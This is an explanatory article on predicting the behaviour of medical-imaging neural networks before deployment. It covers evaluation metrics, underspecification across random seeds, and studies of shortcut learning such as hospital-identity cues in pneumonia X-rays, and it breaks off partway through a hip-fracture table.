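# Predicting how black-box neural networks will behave before deployment, with medical imaging as the main example

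## Neural networks that read medical images and what it means to predict them

A neural network that reads medical images is a program that takes in a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and returns a number, usually the probability that the scan shows a particular disease. Its developers collect scans that doctors have already labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the diagnostic rules by hand. A network trained this way can do about as well as specialists on scans like those it was trained on and then do badly at another hospital, where the scanners or the patients are different. Hospitals deciding whether to buy a network and regulators deciding whether to authorise it want to foresee such failures before deployment, meaning before anyone uses it on real patients. This is one case of a general problem in AI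 safety, which is how to predict what a system will do in conditions where nobody has tried it.

### What imaging software does in late 2026

Radiology has taken up AI more than any other medical specialty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise such software before companies can sell it, keeps a public list of medical devices that contain AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. The FDA granted 18 authorisations in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Roughly a quarter of the entries are scanners with built-in AI that their users may not notice.

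Permission to sell a device is weak evidence that it helps patients. About 96% of the authorisations came through the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, researchers reviewed 1,357 of these devices and found evaluations of patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions, for only three.

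*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) sorts the software by the job it does. Triage software moves scans that probably show something serious to the front of the radiologist's queue. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, reports that its mean time to report a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours after it introduced fracture triage, in a study of more than 510,000 X-rays. Reports on scans without fractures also got faster, so the software may not explain the whole improvement. Detection software marks the suspicious area on the image. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent example for chest X-rays, and the company statement *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) describes another that finds lung nodules of 4 to 30 millimetres on CT. Risk scores estimate the chance of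 disease that may not have appeared yet. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) lists new software that estimates breast cancer risk up to five years ahead from a three-dimensional mammogram.

Software that drafts the radiologist's written report is at an earlier stage. The FDA has given two systems "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. One is a chest X-ray drafter from the company Aidoc, as reported in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The other received the status in November, as announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should regulate devices that generate text or images. Langlotz also describes delegation, in which software picks out scans that no human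 needs to read. Studies suggest this could cover up to half of screening mammograms, and no radiologist would be there to catch a mistake in those scans.

Software mistakes also spread differently from doctors' mistakes. A radiologist who tends to miss a certain kind of fracture misses it in their own patients, and a colleague with different habits may catch it on a second look. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same scan every time. If some property of a scan makes it fail, it fails for every patient whose scan has that property, in every hospital that runs it, and checking the result with a second copy would not reveal the error. Aidoc says its platform has analysed more than 120 million cases and serves nearly 2,000 hospitals. The platform runs many separate programs, so no single fault would affect all of those cases, but a fault that affected one in ten thousand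 would still affect 12,000 cases. Because such faults recur, people can in principle find them in advance and correct them everywhere at once, which they can't do with a doctor's lapse at the end of a long shift.

### From labelled scans to a probability

A scan enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network consists of layers of small computing units. A typical unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers in one patch of the image by a set of adjustable values, called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Units in each later layer do the same with the outputs of the layer before. Early units tend to respond to edges and later ones to increasingly complex shapes (DeGrave, 2024, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*). The last step turns a final total *z* into a probability *p*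 = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Before training, the network's outputs are worthless. For each labelled scan, the training program computes a penalty, commonly −log *p* if the patient had the disease and −log(1 − *p*) if not, where *p* is the network's output. For a diseased scan, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the penalty, then moves all the weights a small step that way. It repeats this with the next batch of scans, often going through the whole collection many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to lungs or tumours, so training can make the network rely on any pattern in the pixels that lowers the penalty. Some networks have come to depend on shortcuts this way. Shortcuts are cues, such as a hospital's own film markers, that go with the label in the training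 data but are not evidence of disease.

Unlike neural networks, older software searched for features that its programmers had chosen. DeGrave describes the ImageChecker M1000, a mammography program that the FDA approved in 1998. It searched for clusters of at least three bright spots, which suggest calcium deposits, and for line segments radiating from a common point, which suggest a mass. Anyone who reads that description can predict some of the program's mistakes without running it. For instance, it is likely to miss a smooth-edged mass with no radiating lines.

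A trained network comes with no such description. It may have millions of weights, and a single weight means nothing apart from the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the insides of networks, reports that many single units also respond to several unrelated things. It adds that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Even simple tasks can lead to surprising solutions. Researchers discovered only after training that one small network, taught to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, was using Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves.

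### Two senses of "black box"

People call such networks black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to understand or one that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model of three short rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts just as accurately. The task therefore does not seem to require a formula too complicated for people to understand. Rudin doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require one, but grants that deep networks have brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

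Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, make the same distinction within medicine, between "extrinsic" opacity, which comes from things like trade secrets, and "intrinsic" opacity, which comes from the model. A court order could end extrinsic opacity, but even publishing every weight of an image network would not end the intrinsic kind, because people could see the inputs and outputs and still not understand how one leads to the other. Intrinsic opacity is the sense of "black box" that makes prediction hard. Secrecy also does harm, because a hospital that cannot find out where a product's training scans came from cannot tell how its own patients differ from the ones in those scans.

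### Measuring a scan reader

Developers normally set aside some of their labelled scans as a held-out test set, which they use only to measure the finished network. These scans come from the same source as the training data. External validation is a harder test because it uses labelled scans from an institution that supplied no training data. Results can differ between the two tests because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a model trained on hospitalised patients and then used in a community clinic. Scans that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and scans that differ from it systematically are out-of-distribution.

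Suppose a network reads chest X-rays for pneumonia and flags every scan it scores above a threshold. The table shows how the network behaves when it moves from the hospital that supplied its training scans to a clinic where pneumonia is rarer but looks the same on X-rays.

| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 50 | 10 |
| Patients with pneumonia whose scans it flags | 45 | 9 |
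| Healthy patients whose scans it flags | 95 | 99 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flagged patients who have pneumonia | 32% | 8% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the network flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Both are the same at the hospital and the clinic in this example, but about one flag in three is correct at the hospital and only one in twelve at the clinic. The same arithmetic applies to real products. Aidoc (2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for eleven findings on abdominal CT. For a condition present in one scan in a hundred, a program with exactly those figures would raise about two false alarms for every correct one.

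Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a change in only one of them is weak evidence that a network has improved or worsened. SimonMed reports that further training on its own patients' scans raised a report-drafting model's sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. Some of that gain may have come from a lower threshold for reporting nodules. A measure called AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the network scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital's 50 diseased and 950 healthy scans make 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.96 would mean that the diseased scan has the higher score in 45,600 of them.

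AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the network is well calibrated at the hospital, about 30 in 100 patients with an output of 30% have pneumonia. At the clinic, about 8 in 100 patients with the same output would have it, because the disease is rarer there, and the AUC would not reflect this difference.

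### What one may want to predict

A hospital deciding whether to buy a network mostly wants to know how well it will perform on average at the new site, in the terms just defined. This prediction is the easiest to check afterwards because it requires only enough labelled local scans. However, it can be correct even if the network performs very poorly for some patients.

Failure in a subgroup therefore has to be predicted separately. Suppose one diseased patient in ten belongs to a group in which the network finds only half the cases. If it finds 94% of the cases among everyone else, its overall sensitivity is still about 90%. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, but someone first has to think of the subgroup and record who belongs to it. Quinn and colleagues describe a model that rated asthmatics with lung infections as low-risk.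 Asthmatics in the data had done well because doctors had treated them intensively, and the model had no information about the treatment. Those ratings would have looked correct on a held-out test set from the same records.

The hardest thing to predict is the network's response to one particular scan. Anyone with the network can run it on an existing scan, but that does not tell a doctor whether the output is right, and before deployment the scans that matter do not exist yet. The useful predictions are conditional, such as how the output would change if the same patient had a pacemaker or had been scanned on a different machine. Someone who could make these predictions for every scan, and had a good idea of which patients will come and what is wrong with them, could also work out the network's average performance and its failures in subgroups. Average performance is not enough to predict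 the response to a single patient's scan.

### What kind of understanding might help

Suppose the pneumonia network depends partly on signs that a scan came from a portable X-ray machine, which staff wheel to patients too ill to walk. At the hospital that supplied the training data, those patients had pneumonia more often, so using this cue lowered the network's penalty during training. Four kinds of knowledge could lead people to expect trouble from this network.

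One way to predict the network's behavior is to test it on varied inputs. Testers who try it on images of sick and healthy patients, from portable and fixed machines at several hospitals, will see more false alarms among healthy patients imaged on portable machines, even if they don't know why. These results predict its behavior on new cases only as far as those cases resemble the ones tested, and testers may miss the pattern if they don't separate the results by machine type.

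Predictions can also draw on knowledge of which features the network relies on. A network relies on a feature if its output depends on that feature. It could also represent a feature, such as the type of imaging machine, without using it. Explanation methods are meant to show which features the network relies on, and most do this by estimating how the output responds to changes in parts of the image. Someone who knows this can foresee errors on a combination of patient and machine that no one has tested.

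The mechanism is the chain of computation from pixels to output. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the question of why a model made a particular decision from the question of how it solves a whole class of problems. Researchers who study the second question call their field mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues set a strict standard, counting a network's decision-making as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. For the pneumonia network, this would mean finding the units that respond to portable machines, and working out how much they add to the final total and whether other signs in the scan can cancel their effect.

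Knowledge of how the new setting differs from the old covers the scanners, the patients, how common the disease is, and how doctors assign the labels, rather than the network's internals. Sometimes a prediction needs little else. In the table above, the clinic's lower rate of pneumonia was enough to forecast that most flags would be wrong, given the sensitivity and specificity measured at the hospital and the assumption that the disease looks the same in both places. More often, this knowledge has to be combined with other information. A clinic that learns it has twice as many portable machines as the training hospital can conclude very little until it also knows whether the network's output depends on the type of machine used.

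## Why a good test score leaves a network's behaviour elsewhere undetermined

A network's score on a held-out test set does not show whether its output depends on the type of X-ray machine, because a network that uses the machine type and one that ignores it can get the same score, however large the test set is. Researchers use the term underspecification for cases where training can yield many models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere.

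### Two rules that agree on every training scan

Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machines stamp a small marker in the corner of each scan they take. Among the 1,000 patients in the training data, staff happened to use these machines for exactly the 99 whose lungs showed a cloudy patch. Ninety of these 99 had pneumonia, as did ten patients with no visible patch. A lung rule that flags every scan with a patch and a marker rule that flags every scan with a marker would therefore flag the same 99 scans.

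A second hospital uses portable machines for 30% of its patients, whether or not they have pneumonia. The table shows what each rule does there, assuming that pneumonia is as common and looks the same as at the first hospital.

| | Training hospital, either rule | Second hospital, lung rule | Second hospital, marker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 100 patients with pneumonia | 90 | 90 | 30 |
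| Flagged, of 900 patients without it | 9 | 9 | 270 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 70% |
| Share of flagged patients who have pneumonia | 91% | 91% | 10% |

At the second hospital the marker rule is useless, since pneumonia is as common among the patients it flags as among patients in general. Held-out scans from the training hospital would not have revealed this if they contained the same coincidence. Testing on ten times as many would only have given more precise estimates of the 90% and the 99%. Real data would probably include a few patients with a patch and no marker, but so few would barely change the average.

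A network doesn't have to adopt either rule outright. Take the smallest network that could do this task, with one weight *a* for the patch and another weight *b* for the marker:

*z* = *aL* + *bM* + *c*

Here *L* is 1 if the scan shows a patch and 0 if not, *M* is the same for the marker, and *c* is a constant that training also adjusts. As before, the output is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). On every training scan *L* equals *M*, so changing *a* and *b* without changing their sum leaves the penalty the same. The penalty is lowest when the output is 91% for scans with both features (90 of 99 have pneumonia) and about 1% for the rest (10 of 901). That requires *c* to be about −4.5 and *a* + *b* to be about 6.8.

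Each training step changes *a* in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*L* and *b* in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*M*, where *y* is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. Since *L* equals *M*, both weights always change by the same amount, so training preserves the difference between their randomly generated starting values. If *a* starts at 2 and *b* at −2, they finish at about 5.4 and 1.4, and the network relies mostly on the lung. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones, and the network then relies mostly on the marker. Both networks give identical outputs for every scan at the training hospital. For a patient at the second hospital who has a cloudy patch but was X-rayed on a fixed machine, the network that relies mostly on the lung gives a 71% probability of pneumonia, while the one that relies mostly on the marker gives 4%.

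The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. In a full-sized network, the seed typically determines the starting values of some or all of the weights and the order in which the training program uses the scans. Developers have no medical reason to prefer one seed to another.

### The set of equally good models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account. Let *R*(*f*) be the average penalty of a model *f* on new cases from the same source as the training data. Many of the models that a training procedure could return may have an *R*(*f*) close to the lowest achievable, and the paper calls the set of these models *F*\*. In the example, *F*\* includes every way of dividing 6.8 between the two weights. A held-out test gives good evidence that a model belongs to *F*\*,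 but doesn't show which member it is. This matters to patients only if the members would behave differently at the next hospital, because the seed determines which one training returns.

A stress test uses inputs chosen to reveal such differences. Testers can compare accuracy across subgroups, or measure it on altered images or images from another source. They can also change one thing in a scan and see whether the output changes. Erasing the marker from the training hospital's own scans would be enough to expose the network that relies on it, but testers would have to suspect the marker first.

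Networks can also fail elsewhere for reasons other than underspecification. For instance, chest drains appear in X-rays of patients whom doctors have already treated for a collapsed lung, so a network that uses the drains to detect a collapsed lung may score higher on held-out scans than one that does not. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural and expect every retrained copy of a network to share them. Underspecification should instead make the copies differ, which researchers can check by retraining the network and comparing the results.

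The same problem arises in models far simpler than neural networks. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is how many days they stay infectious. Epidemiologists can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not *β* and *D* separately. A *β* of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a *β* of 0.7 with a *D* of 2. In the standard model, the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 51%. To tell such epidemics apart, epidemiologists use outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

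Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define the degree of underspecification as the share of all possible models, by volume, in the largest group whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but disagree on nearly every out-of-distribution case. Taken literally, this is too strict for yes-or-no outputs, because at least two of any three models must agree on each case. Their practical method, which is easier to defend, trains several networks at once, penalises them for responding to the same changes in the image, and counts how many can still do the task. On one set of questions about photographs, three networks gave the same answers to most of the familiar questions while relying on different parts of the pictures. They conclude that one cannot tell from familiar data which model will do best on unfamiliar data without an assumption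 about how the two are related.

### Retraining the same network

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that differed only in their seed. They trained the copies on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on ordinary photographs, degraded versions of those photographs (ImageNet-C), and pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet). The standard deviation in the table measures how far the copies typically were from their average.

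| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. A copy's standard score was also of little use for predicting its score on degraded images, since none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. More training data did not remove the difference in spread. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on a far bigger image collection, varied by 0.09 points on the standard test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

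The table also shows that pixelation lowered the accuracy of all 50 copies by more than 50 points, and the differences between copies are small compared with that drop. Someone who knew that the images would be pixelated could have tested any one copy on such images and predicted the accuracy of the other 49 fairly well. The standard score alone would not have been enough to predict any copy's accuracy on those images.

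In a smaller medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. But a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes gave a *p*-value of 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in a thousand. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed predicted probability could therefore refer different patients depending on which copy it used.

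The evidence on skin disease is much weaker. Ten copies of a skin-condition network varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall, which could suggest that the seed affects how fairly a network treats patients. To check this, D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels at random and measured how much variation appeared by chance. The variation was consistent with sampling noise for types II, III and V on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from lightest to darkest skin (*p* = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42). Only the variation for type IV looked systematic (*p* = 0.03). However, four independent comparisons have about an 11% chance of producing at least one *p*-value that low by luck, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

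Another of their experiments is the most similar to the marker example, but it used hospital records rather than images. They trained 15 models to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using five seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 had similar scores on held-out records. They then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. This changed how the hospital's routine appeared in the records but not the relevant kidney measurements. Performance fell by different amounts for different models. When two models differed only in seed, the changes to the records mostly altered their decisions about different patients and times, so the seed had affected how strongly each model relied on hospital routine.

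### Separating real differences from luck

Some of the spread in test scores between retrained copies comes from which images happen to be in the test set. Two networks may be equally accurate in general but get different borderline images right, so one will usually score higher on a particular test set by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) calculates that, for a task with two labels, the variance in test error between copies is about *e*/(2*n*), where *e* is their average error rate and *n* is the number of test images. The formula assumes that the copies are well calibrated as a group, so that among scans that 30% of the copies call diseased, about 30% are diseased. With a 10% error rate and 500 test scans, the standard deviation is √(0.1/1,000), or 1 percentage point, even if all the copies are equally accurate in general.

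Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet on ImageNet and subtracted the variation due to luck. The remaining standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on standard images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. This supports the claim that seeds matter more on unfamiliar images, using far more copies than D'Amour and colleagues had. It also shows that the effect can be modest. Among 50 copies, the best and worst would typically differ by just over a point on sketches. Choosing the copy with the best test score doesn't help much. In a separate experiment on small photographs, the quarter of copies that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

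Other evidence suggests that training data from several sources can reduce the problem. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built around real differences between data sources, reports an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 points out-of-distribution and 2.0 points in-distribution. These averages exclude two datasets where small subgroups made the scores noisier. Most of the benchmark's training sets come from several sources, which may be why the two figures are close. In the marker example, adding scans from a second hospital would have removed the coincidence and penalised networks that relied on the marker. This would not help with a cue that misleads in the same way at every hospital in the training data.

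A test score is often useful for telling strong models from weak ones, even when the data changes. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that, across many models and several kinds of distribution shift, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The relationship was often nearly linear, though there were clear exceptions. However, a test score is little help in choosing between models that score the same, which are the ones underspecification concerns. A relationship between average accuracies also doesn't show which features a network relies on or which patients it fails.

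Recent medical studies have found large differences between seeds on outside data, though with few retrained copies. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a network that grades diabetic retinopathy and measured their agreement with doctors' grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement averaged 0.882 (standard deviation 0.009) on images from the training collection and 0.410 (standard deviation 0.057) on a separate collection. On the separate images, the copies detected between 16% and 35% of cases serious enough to refer. Here too, most of the drop in performance was common to every copy, and even the best one would have been unsafe for screening.

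The effect of the seed also depends on the task. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* tests two systems that outline brain tumours on outside scans from a collection called BraTS-Africa. Changing only the detector's seed changed the results for the tumour's core by as much as switching systems did, but for the whole tumour, the seed's effect was far smaller than the gap between the two systems.

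### Different answers for the same patient

Retrained copies of a network can also give different predictions for individual patients at the hospital that supplied the training data, even when their average performance there is nearly the same. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained a chest X-ray network 50 times, changing only the order in which it received the scans. The copies' AUCs for pneumonia differed by no more than about 0.02. For each copy and each of 14 findings, they then ranked all 22,433 test X-rays by score. An X-ray's highest and lowest ranks across the copies differed by 43 percentile points on average. For pneumonia, one X-ray ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile, depending on the copy.

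Both results can be true because the AUC doesn't change when two diseased patients swap scores, even if one of them drops below the threshold for a flag. The 43-point figure compares the two most extreme of 50 copies, so it overstates the change a hospital would see if it replaced one copy with another. Doctors are inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rereading abdominal CT scans disagreed with their own earlier readings 25% of the time.

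Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 1,500 networks and five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of cases on which at least one copy's prediction differed from the others' ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound networks were trained on only 546 images and tested on only 156.

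Lockfisch and colleagues call the copies equally valid because, in their main analysis, all but two had accuracies statistically indistinguishable from that of the best copy of the same design. That analysis is lenient because it only checks whether the uncertainty ranges around two accuracies overlap. They also ran a stricter test that compares two copies image by image. Under that test, only 12% of the other copies of one design on abdominal CT were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set. Some of the disagreement was therefore between better and worse networks. Even so, every combination included at least one other copy that was indistinguishable from the best under the stricter test.

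Running several copies together helps only partly. Zech and colleagues found that averaging ten copies cut the variation in an X-ray's score by nearly 70%, but a steady average can still be wrong. In the marker example, averaging the lung-leaning and marker-leaning networks gives about 38% both for a patient with only a patch and for a patient with only a marker. Lockfisch and colleagues instead had groups of copies give an answer only when all agreed, and pass the other cases to a doctor. This method would send both of these patients to a doctor, because the two networks disagree about them. It would still miss any mistake that every copy makes, and some of the chest X-rays in their study got the same wrong label from copy after copy.

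### Claims that one network beats another

A hospital choosing between two products will often compare their published scores. Each score usually comes from a single trained network, so part of any lead may be due to a lucky random seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimated how much this weakens such comparisons. They built on work by Christodoulou and colleagues, who calculated the probability that the higher-scoring method is really no better. That group did not consider seeds, and still put the probability above 5% in 86% of the classification papers they examined.

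For programs that outline organs or tumours, Sanchez and colleagues add the variance due to seeds to the ordinary sampling variance:

total variance = sampling variance + *δ*_A² + *δ*_B²

where *δ*_A and *δ*_B are the standard deviations between retrained copies of methods A and B. They set both to 1 point, a middling value among published figures that ran from 0.2 to 2.4. A larger test set shrinks the sampling variance but not the seed terms, which leave an uncertainty of √2, or about 1.4 points, however many scans there are. With an unlimited test set, a method that led by 1 point would still have about a one in four chance of being no better, and the lead would have to exceed about 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. Real test sets are small, so the requirement is higher. In their simulations of classification, test sets with fewer than 300 scans needed a lead of more than 6 points.

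These thresholds are probably too strict for large test sets. The published figures came from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, on which retrained copies would score differently by chance alone. By Jordan's formula, copies with a 10% error rate would vary by 1.8 points on 157 scans without any real difference between them. The formula is for accuracy, which the published figures don't measure, but the same reasoning suggests that much of the supposed seed effect is sampling noise, which the first term already counts. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate false claims on large test sets. The warning is stronger for comparisons on outside data, where real differences between seeds are larger. Boumeshed and colleagues note that leads of a few hundredths on their agreement scale mean little on such data without repeated training.

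### Adding information, and the question of harm

If underspecification is the problem, developers can in principle fix it without losing accuracy, because *F*\* may already contain a model that relies on the right features. They need a reason beyond the test score to select that model. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and its held-out performance did not fall. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Two types of model trained on the same data learned different relations between cancer stage and survival, and each implied that a more advanced stage sometimes improves a patient's chances. The researchers asked clinicians which relations should run in only one direction and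 built the answers into training, again with no loss of performance. This is harder with images, because a doctor can say that survival should not improve with stage but cannot easily write down how a probability should depend on a million pixels.

How often the choice of seed harms patients is unknown. Lockfisch and colleagues say they did not assess the effects on doctors' decisions or patient outcomes, and the other experiments also used stored data. Many of the differences between copies may not matter. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the highest pneumonia output for an X-ray was typically about six times the lowest, but the average output was only 1.2%, and a rise from 0.5% to 3% may not change what a doctor does. Other differences could matter a great deal. Among the 457 images of referable eye disease in the outside collection used by Boumeshed and colleagues, the best of the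 four copies found 160 and the worst about 73. A clinic relying on the worst copy alone would have missed disease in about 87 more images than with the best copy, which itself missed 297.

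## Investigations of image classifiers that relied on the wrong cue

Retraining a network can show that its copies rely on different features, but not which ones. Researchers have to investigate a particular network to identify those features, and several teams have done so since 2018. They usually suspected a shortcut because of something odd in the test results or in how the images were collected. Some then rearranged the test cases so that the suspected cue no longer correlated with the disease. Others changed the cue in the images and recorded the effect on the output.

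### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

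The held-out score was suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the network did better on the mixture than on either hospital's X-rays alone. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays. The mixture was easier because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. The AUC compares each diseased case with each healthy one, and in nearly three-quarters of these pairs the diseased case came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, regardless of the lungs, would get all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues found that this rule has an AUC of 0.861.

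A network could use such a rule only if it could identify the hospital from an X-ray. A second network, trained to do this, was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, although the network's value for a region also reflects some of the pixels around it.

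This proves that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it. To test reliance, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
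|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out X-rays. As the rates moved apart, the held-out AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error around the Indiana AUCs of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

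The shortcut may also have distorted the forecast of the network's performance more than it reduced the performance itself. In Indiana, the original network, trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 for training on NIH X-rays alone and 0.756 for Mount Sinai X-rays alone, though the margins of error were again wide. The original network might therefore have been a good choice for an Indiana hospital, provided the hospital didn't expect it to reach the forecast score of 0.931.

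A network trained and used at a single hospital can have the same fault. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered how the network told the X-rays apart only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed.

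### Hip fractures in matched patients

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) looked for the same kind of fault using 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Its image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the image alone, similar models could also identify the scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79). Hospital records of how the patient was handled, such as the department, scanner and date, predicted fractures better than the image did (0.89). Adding the image to those records did not improve the predictions.

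To find out what the image model depended on, the team tested how well it could tell the 207 fracture cases in the test set from different groups of healthy patients. They first chose healthy patients at random, then chose ones who increasingly resembled the patients with fractures. The threshold for flagging an X-ray stayed nearly the same.

| How the healthy X-rays were matched to the fractures | AUC | Fractures flagged | Healthy X-rays flagged |
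|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Also scanner, department and other hospital records | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

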